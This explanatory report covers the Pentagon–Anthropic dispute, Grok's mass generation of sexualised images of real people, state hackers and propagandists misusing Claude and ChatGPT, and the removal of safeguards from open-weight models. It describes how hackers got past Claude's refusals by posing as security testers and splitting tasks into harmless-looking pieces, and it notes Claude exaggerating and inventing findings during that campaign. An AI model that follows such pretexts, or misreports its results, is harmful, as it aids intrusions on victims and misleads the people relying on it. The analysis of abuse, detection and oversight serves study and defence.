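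On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

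At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

The war on Iran began the next day. Claude reportedly remained part of Maven, the system staff used to plan the first day's strikes. Neither of Anthropic's exceptions applied to that work, because people approved the targets and the targets were abroad. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both exceptions, they would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab.

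On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. Officials normally use such designations for companies tied to foreign adversaries. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The California case concerned Section 3252, a law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that officials had punished the company for its criticism of the government, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

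Lin relied mainly on the government's own reasoning. The only risk analysis was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result, but the Pentagon's rules assign that task to its intelligence under secretary. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a war, a claim the government later dropped. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was becoming hostile in the press. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another AI supplier.

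The second case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation during the case because it did not want judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt its "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports.

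The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of the laws, since the appeals court accepted that Section 3252 requires a bad motive, but they conflict on the facts. Lin concluded that the government acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The judges also treated the overseas operation differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. In the California case, nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

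Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at hostile or deceptive acts, and that under the majority's reading a contractor that wants to keep its safety rules must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a law firm's analysis in National Law Review, adds that almost any software company can push an update or cut off a customer who does not pay, so the government could now call almost any of them a risk.

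By then the Pentagon was already moving away from Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the move was nearly ready. After the ruling, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael was a little less absolute, saying it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

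On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

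The appeals ruling covers the Pentagon and its contractors, and the rest of the government can still buy from Anthropic. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given approved public-sector security teams access, through Amazon's US government cloud, to Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that finds software vulnerabilities.

### What the other suppliers accepted

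The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic from the start. OpenAI won a contract worth up to US$200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each received one of the same size in July. According to Axios, xAI, which makes the Grok models, agreed in February 2026 to allow all lawful uses of its models in classified work. OpenAI announced its own deal as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic.

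OpenAI's limits sound much like the ones the Pentagon had rejected. In July OpenAI stated that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contract wording OpenAI published in February set narrower limits. It allowed all lawful purposes and barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to those rules as they stood at the time, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting them.

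A limit worded this way forbids only what the government already forbids itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, does not ban them. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor, but Anthropic did want different wording, which would rule out some uses that were legal.

### Who should decide what the military may do

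One argument for the government is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can remove the managers who write a company's usage policy. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises a brief that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed in support of the government. In it, the institute argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic's two exceptions may be popular, but a different company could refuse to support a defensive war that most voters want, and its managers would have no more right to decide the matter than Anthropic's.

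The government also argues that Claude may be unreliable. Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov, but training can make a model refuse requests, and users may not find out until they need the model. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Unlike a hospital or an office, a military unit under fire cannot wait for such a fix, and phoning Anthropic for an exception would hardly be better.

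Testing reduces this risk. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new Claude model on the kinds of tasks they plan to give it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. These tests would reveal a model that regularly refuses a planned task, though they might miss a rare refusal in an unusual situation. Tests of competing models have the same limit, since any language model can fail unexpectedly whether or not its provider has a strict usage policy. In California, the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other AI model.

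The two exceptions also seem less restrictive than the Pentagon has suggested. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, but RedState, which is generally sympathetic to the administration, reports that the company allowed weapons development.

Anthropic's side can answer that "lawful" is a weak limit when technology moves faster than legislation. Suppose an agency lawfully holds location records for 10 million people, and an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's habits and friends from them. Doing this for everyone would take about 5,000 analysts a year. No agency would do it, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid it. An AI system could do the same work quickly and cheaply under the same law. For autonomous weapons, the relevant rule is largely the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite, so "all lawful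 uses" partly means whatever the Pentagon decides to allow itself.

Anthropic also argues that a supplier may decline to take part. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider, so it did not have to accept the exceptions. The government replies that ending one contract would not have removed Claude from the products of the Pentagon's many contractors. The appeals court accepted this reasoning and allowed a "clean break". Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors, and pointed out that Michael's memo did not mention the problem.

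The argument from elections is convincing about who should command the military, but it does not follow that every company must sell the military whatever it asks for. The reliability argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to change suppliers, which both courts agreed it may do. It is a much weaker reason to bar military contractors from doing any business with the supplier, an order that even the government's lawyers did not defend.

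But Anthropic's refusal achieved little as a safeguard. The company could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, and the Pentagon stopped using its products about eight months after the designation. One supplier's refusal can delay a use and make it public, but it can prevent the use only if every other capable supplier refuses too. Other companies also know from the designation that refusing may harm them.

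### AI that obeys whoever commands it

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a reason to worry about obedient AI even in a democracy. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to hold the streets and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, and obeyed whoever commanded them, a leader would need very few people to cooperate.

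Replacing people with obedient AI can make resistance to an illegal order much less likely, even if most people would obey. Suppose an order needs 100 people to carry it out, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If AI replaces 95 of them, the chance falls to about 10%. One refusal will not always stop an order, and people influence one another, so real figures would differ. But each replacement removes a chance for someone to object, even if the people who remain are as principled as before.

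Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments agree in advance on rules against AI systems assisting a coup, and build those rules into the systems and the contracts for them. They also warn of AI with secret loyalties, which would seem to serve its users while actually serving whoever had tampered with it. To guard against this, they want outside experts to inspect the most capable models.

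One reply is that no one can hold a model accountable for refusing an order. A soldier who disobeys may face a court martial, where judges can decide whether the order was illegal, but Leo XIV argued that a machine cannot answer for anything. Soldiers also decide individually, while thousands of copies of one model would tend to refuse or obey together, depending on how a few employees had trained it. That would give the company a power that no individual soldier has, which is close to the government's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto.

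The reply is strongest against a model with wide discretion to judge whether its orders are right. It is weaker against a few published rules, since anyone can read them, argue about them and test whether the model follows them. The effect of a refusal also depends on the task. If a model declines to fire a weapon by itself, an officer who can be held responsible can still decide to fire. If it declines to analyse the records of 10 million people, there may be nobody else to do the work. Refusing mass surveillance therefore gives a company much more power over the government than refusing to run autonomous weapons.

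Congress could settle part of this by deciding which military uses are off limits, and voters could then judge its members on that decision. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A law on its own would not stop a leader who was prepared to break it, the case that worries Davidson and colleagues. Developers would have to build models beforehand that refuse to help such a leader, and the Pentagon would have to agree to buy them.

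## Grok and the sexualised images of real people

Around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, produced millions of sexualised images of real people, some of them children. Grok published the images on X, the social network that xAI also owned, so the company could see what users were asking for and could refuse. Anthropic, by contrast, could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. xAI began to block the most common kind of request about two weeks after the surge started.

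### How the images spread

In late 2025, xAI gave Grok's account on X a feature for editing pictures. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes how users could ask the account to change a photograph of a real person with an instruction of a few words. Grok then posted the altered version in public. It did not need the person's permission, and no employee approved the result. Many users asked Grok to undress women or pose them sexually, and some did the same to pictures of children.

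The company had early warning of the problem. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would already undress women on X. In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy" mode for sexual content, according to TechSpot.

On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The victims of the sexualised images included actresses, musicians and ordinary users. One woman replied to a sexualised picture of herself, "I didn’t give you my permission". By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake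 sexual images of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

Three groups estimated how many of Grok's pictures were sexualised. Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, had two AI models sort the images and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, drew a random sample. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, covers images mostly from before the peak.

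| Group | Images examined | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised, and 0.5% were sexualised images of children |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

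The Times concluded that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, by extrapolating from a sample to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made in that time.

CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on only 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging a person's age from a picture adds uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the finding, because 23,000 is the middle of a range and CCDH's count includes pictures of children in swimwear,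 which may not all meet a legal definition of abuse material.

Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH also did not examine the original photographs, the requests or whether the people shown had consented. Its three million images therefore include some of people who, like Musk, were happy to appear that way. The Times used a different method and counted only women, and still reached a figure in the millions.

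### What xAI changed

At the start of January, a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). But X put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", which could mean a permanent suspension or a report to the police.

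On 8 January X restricted image-making through Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but Grok would still undress people for anyone who paid, and the web version still did it for free, as Futurism reported. Requiring payment may make abusive users easier to trace, but it does not protect the person in the picture.

About a week later, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, had already linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according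 to Indicator. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that later tests by Reuters found Grok still complied with such requests.

X was also slow to remove the existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could open the image, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

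Internal documents suggest that understaffing left xAI badly prepared. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Checking every image for five seconds during the surge would have taken about 85 people working eight hours a day, and they still could not have told whether the person shown had consented. Refusing the requests automatically was the practical option, and rivals were already doing it. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, points to existing safeguards in ChatGPT and Claude.

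X had a reason to hesitate. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

### Governments' responses

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok on 10 and 11 January. They lifted the blocks within about three weeks, after X had added restrictions and given assurances. The blocks put pressure on X with little downside for the governments, but they also stopped every harmless use of Grok in those countries. They coincided with investigations and public anger elsewhere, so nobody can say how much of X's policy change they caused.

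Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks before it changed its service, kept illegal images from users and removed them quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases Ofcom can ask a court to block a site. Before it can fine X, Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply. The investigation was only entering its decision phase in mid-October, nine months after it began.

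In early January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. It then investigated X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". On 3 December she was still waiting for a result.

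That delay is normal for the Commission. It has opened more than a dozen cases under the Digital Services Act since 2023 and has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. One was X, fined €120 million in December 2025 for other failings. The Commission says its decisions must survive a court challenge and that it cares more about improving services than imposing fines. Both are fair points, but while investigators prepared their cases, the only limits on Grok were the ones X chose to add.

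In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop making and distributing such images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. But victims must first find the picture, and strangers may have copied it by then. The Act defines intimate images roughly as those showing nudity or sexual activity, so many of Grok's swimwear pictures would not qualify. It also doesn't require AI systems to refuse to make sexualised images of real people.

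### What the European ban requires

According to Euronews (2026), European law had mainly treated such images as a problem of content and privacy, which left regulators pursuing images that already existed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, banned AI systems that generate such images, with effect from 2 December 2026. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, argued the ban would stop the abuse at its source, whereas earlier rules had left victims to seek a remedy.

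The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks it either by selling a system built for this purpose, or by offering a general system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without major technical modification. The second test fits Grok, because it was not sold as an undressing tool.

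The preamble to the European Union's law lists possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A usage policy alone is therefore not enough, since it would prevent very little. A provider also cannot easily claim that protection is impossible when its competitors already have it.

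The duty on users is narrower. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the forbidden material, and someone who uses AI privately is not a deployer under the definitions in the European Union's *Chapter II*. A man who asks a chatbot to undress his neighbour in a photo may still commit a crime under national law, but the AI Act does not penalise him and holds the provider responsible instead.

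The new ban should be easier to enforce than the Digital Services Act, which requires the Commission to show that a platform managed its risks badly, a task that involves years of internal documents. An inspector enforcing the ban can test a system by typing in requests, and the preamble allows such tests even for child abuse material. According to National Law Review, the EU's AI Office supervises AI that is part of a very large platform and can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

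However, the ban covers only images that reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, and the preamble excludes partly nude pictures that do neither. Many of the bikini pictures of adults that caused the scandal would remain legal under the ban, so X's rule against revealing clothing is stricter than the law.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. The next day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, and the Commission's guidelines on it will remain in draft until at least 8 January 2027. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions will achieve more than vigorous enforcement of the old ones would.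 For Grok, the two laws complement each other, since one covers how X manages its platform and the other covers what the chatbot will produce.

### Whether only the users were to blame

X was right that users were responsible for their requests. They chose the victims, and anyone who asked for a sexual image of a child deserves prosecution. Some also worked hard to get around the safeguards, exchanging tips on the messaging service Telegram.

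But people on X behaved differently because the tool was easy to use and its owner publicised it, not because they had become 14 times as abusive in nine days. The comparison with a knife, which the neutrality thesis relies on, also fails here. A knife maker sells the knife and someone else does the cutting, whereas xAI's system made each picture and posted it on the company's own network.

A filter would almost certainly prevent more of these images than prosecution, because it acts on every request, while a prosecutor handles one person at a time. No published count isolates the effect of X's January rule, so the figures in this example are invented, apart from the three million images. Suppose those images came from 300,000 accounts, and an investigator needed two hours per account to identify the user and prepare a case. That work would occupy about 350 investigators for a year, and every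 image would already be public. If a filter had refused 90% of the requests, 2.7 million of the images would never have existed, and one team could have installed it.

Pursuing users still matters for the worst cases. If 5,000 accounts had made the images of children and each took 20 hours to investigate, about 60 investigators could finish in a year. Prosecutions may deter others, and they can reach people who move to other tools after Grok refuses them. Those tools are easy to find. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post on X that invited readers to see their neighbours without clothes. Marsh also complains that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into the problem. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a message board where people make such images for one another on request, partly with models that anyone can download.

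### Free expression and blocking too much

Musk responded to Ofcom's investigation by accusing Britain of looking for an excuse to censor, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Ofcom's response to this kind of criticism is that it doesn't tell platforms which posts to remove, and judges only whether they take proper steps against illegal content. But a platform that fears a large fine may still remove legal posts to be safe.

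Filters also make mistakes. A rule against revealing clothing stops a woman from editing her own holiday photograph, a shop from showing swimwear on a model who agreed to it, and a satirist from mocking a politician. If a tenth of CCDH's three million images had shown people who consented, blocking them all would have stopped 300,000 wanted pictures along with 2.7 million unwanted ones. Wrongly refusing a picture does less harm than wrongly allowing one, because someone Grok refuses can use an ordinary photo editor, but a woman cannot take back a picture of herself that thousands of strangers have seen.

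European lawmakers tried to limit the ban's effect on free expression. It does not cover cartoons, unidentifiable people or images made with the subject's consent, and a provider whose system was not built to make the banned images needs only reasonable safeguards. That largely addresses a concern AlgorithmWatch raised in April, before the EU adopted the law. The group supported action against Grok but warned that a broad ban could punish providers, especially of open-source AI, whose users bypassed sensible precautions. The Commission and the courts have yet to decide which safeguards are reasonable for a company that releases its whole model and cannot refuse requests afterwards.

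## Hackers, propagandists and models anyone can download

European regulators have some power over xAI because the company wants to keep doing business in Europe. They have much less over a spy agency or a propaganda team that never meant to follow the rules. A provider can watch for such people on its own service and close their accounts, but it can do neither if they download a model and run it on their own computers.

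### Spies who used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) blames a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

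Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The hackers picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an attack and choosing which data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. The hackers were the humans in the loop, and their oversight made the operation work better.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got round this by claiming to be security professionals testing defences, and by giving Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. The attack was eventually detected because it was sustained.

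A long hacking campaign is easier to spot than a single request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter flags 1% of requests from honest security testers and 3% of requests from hackers. One flag is weak evidence, but after 2,000 requests an honest tester would have about 20 flags and a hacker about 60. A provider that investigated every account with at least 40 flags would catch over 99% of the hackers and wrongly investigate about one honest tester in 20,000. This assumes that flags occur independently and that each hacker uses one account. A hacker who spread the 2,000 requests over 20 accounts would have about three flags on each, and about 8% of honest testers would have at least three flags after 100 requests.

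Anthropic gave no start date, so the public cannot tell how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed. During its ten-day investigation, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Each victim could see only its own network, while Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions and the whole list of targets. But it could not see what they did with other tools. It also found signs that they had passed their access to victims' networks to other teams, so banning the accounts could not by itself get the intruders out.

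### Propagandists who used ChatGPT

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian team ran a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The team also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, it circulated a recording in which a water official seemed to warn that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government had to deny the claim, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by NBC News.

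OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at five on a six-level scale, its highest rating so far, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. None of the five campaigns OpenAI described in May 2024 had scored above two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The higher rating may reflect more effective propaganda or better detection.

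The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Because the reports covered pay, hiring and dismissals, OpenAI could conclude that the team controlled the institute and was not just watching it. The institute's website contained mostly original work by real people. In KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught". The reports were not reliable evidence of success, because the team asked ChatGPT to find incidents it could take credit for and OpenAI could not confirm all of the team's claims.

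The Iranian team invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The campaign had therefore been running for about 15 months, though the team may not have used ChatGPT from the start. The Russian fakes date back to at least March 2026.

OpenAI judged that both campaigns closely resembled earlier ones from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Linvill thinks the Iranians gained more than that, because a few years ago they would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

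### What a ban achieves

Banning a team's accounts doesn't remove what the team has already made. After the October bans, posts by one of the invented journalists were still on the US news site Daily Kos, where anyone can post in the community section without review. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes earlier bans, in August, of accounts in Russia that promoted another fake group of experts, the International Burke Institute. ChatGPT had written promotional posts for the institute, but not the articles on its website. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site stayed online and kept publishing. The Council had reason to investigate because the institute listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

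Banned users also come back. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). One was a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier and that was by then also using other companies' AI tools. A catalogue kept by Germany's Fraunhofer institute links Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse to 37 groups. These figures count only the groups the companies caught, so they cannot show what share of misuse the companies find.

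Bans still do some good, because they slow a team down and because the investigations behind them give victims and editors information they could not have got elsewhere. But bans work only if the provider can see what its customers are doing, and the Pentagon's use of Claude showed that it cannot always do so, even on a paid service.

### Why the same methods fail for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can then run it on their own computers. The developer sees no requests, cannot close an account and cannot recall the copies. Its remaining control is the licence, which works only if the developer learns of a breach and can sue someone, and some licences hardly restrict use. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked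 to China's army had built a military chatbot on one of them. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the model off.

People who lose access to one service may look for a model they can download. OpenAI found that a group of Chinese-language accounts that had asked ChatGPT for help with phishing was also looking to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters.

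A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who download the model can remove those refusals by training it further. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined methods meant to prevent this and found that small changes to the test could make an apparently durable safeguard fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove than those on closed models.

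Another method is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with texts related to biological threats in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their models were more than ten times better than models with earlier safeguards at resisting later attempts to teach them the missing material. Leaving the texts out did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. The method would also be hard to apply to hacking, which uses much the same skills as ordinary programming.

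How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in November 2024 and about three months on average in October 2025, using different measures. The best open-weight models, now mostly Chinese, remain months behind. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may therefore become available to everyone within a year, unless open-weight developers withhold it.

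Both the spies and the propagandists used closed models on services where the provider could watch them. Providers can report only on their own services, so a team that did everything on a downloaded model would not appear in their reports. These cases therefore don't show that open-weight models are a minor problem.

### The case for openness

Open-weight models let outside researchers examine and change an AI system without asking its developer. The tests of safeguards described above would have been hard to do on a closed model. Openness also helps the kind of careful oversight that worked in Swedish breast screening. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using the version it has tested, without sending patient data elsewhere.

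Another argument for open models is competition. A small company can build a product on a free model without depending on a rival, and the threat of free alternatives limits what the largest providers can charge. Openness also makes it harder for a few companies, or a government that controls them, to decide what everyone else may do with AI. A foreign ministry that relies on an American service could lose access in a political dispute, but it would keep any model it had downloaded.

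People who defend computer systems have a more specific need for models they can run themselves. A security tester's request can look exactly like a hacker's, so a cautious provider may refuse both. If the hacker then uses a downloaded model and the defender has no alternative, the refusal would make matters worse. Defenders may also be unable to send confidential details of their networks to another company.

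These arguments are strong for most models, which add little to what criminals can already do. They are weaker for a model that is much better than its predecessors at hacking or biology, because publication can't be undone. A developer can at least test for the worst case before publishing. Before OpenAI published the parameters of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and added little to what other open-weight models could do.

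Comparing a new model only with the best one already available is reasonable for one release, but it can mislead over many. If every developer does this, each increase in danger may look small while the total becomes large. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this, though someone would have to decide where to set it and persuade developers in several countries to respect it.

### Identity checks, chips and a head start for defenders

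OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, and both influence teams connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Instead of relying on location, providers could ask for proof of identity, as banks do. That would make it harder to return after a ban or to spread suspicious requests over 20 accounts. But the Russian team had real employees in Latin America who could have opened accounts in good faith, and a state can supply false papers. Identity checks also take some privacy from honest users, which matters most to people such as dissidents. A provider could limit that loss by asking for identification only from customers who want its models' most dangerous abilities.

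Sharing information between AI companies would help because a group that splits its work between several companies' models looks less suspicious to each of them. Anthropic's reporting has already helped OpenAI link one operation to others. However, the companies are competitors and have promised their customers confidentiality. Sharing could also spread mistakes, so an honest security tester whom one company wrongly banned might lose access everywhere.

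Governments can also restrict the chips that AI needs. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a shipment of chips is easier to trace than a file. The United States has limited chip exports to China since October 2022, tightening and loosening the rules several times. Such limits can slow the training of new models and make it expensive to run one for millions of people, but they do little to stop a small group from running a public model, which takes far less computing power than training one.

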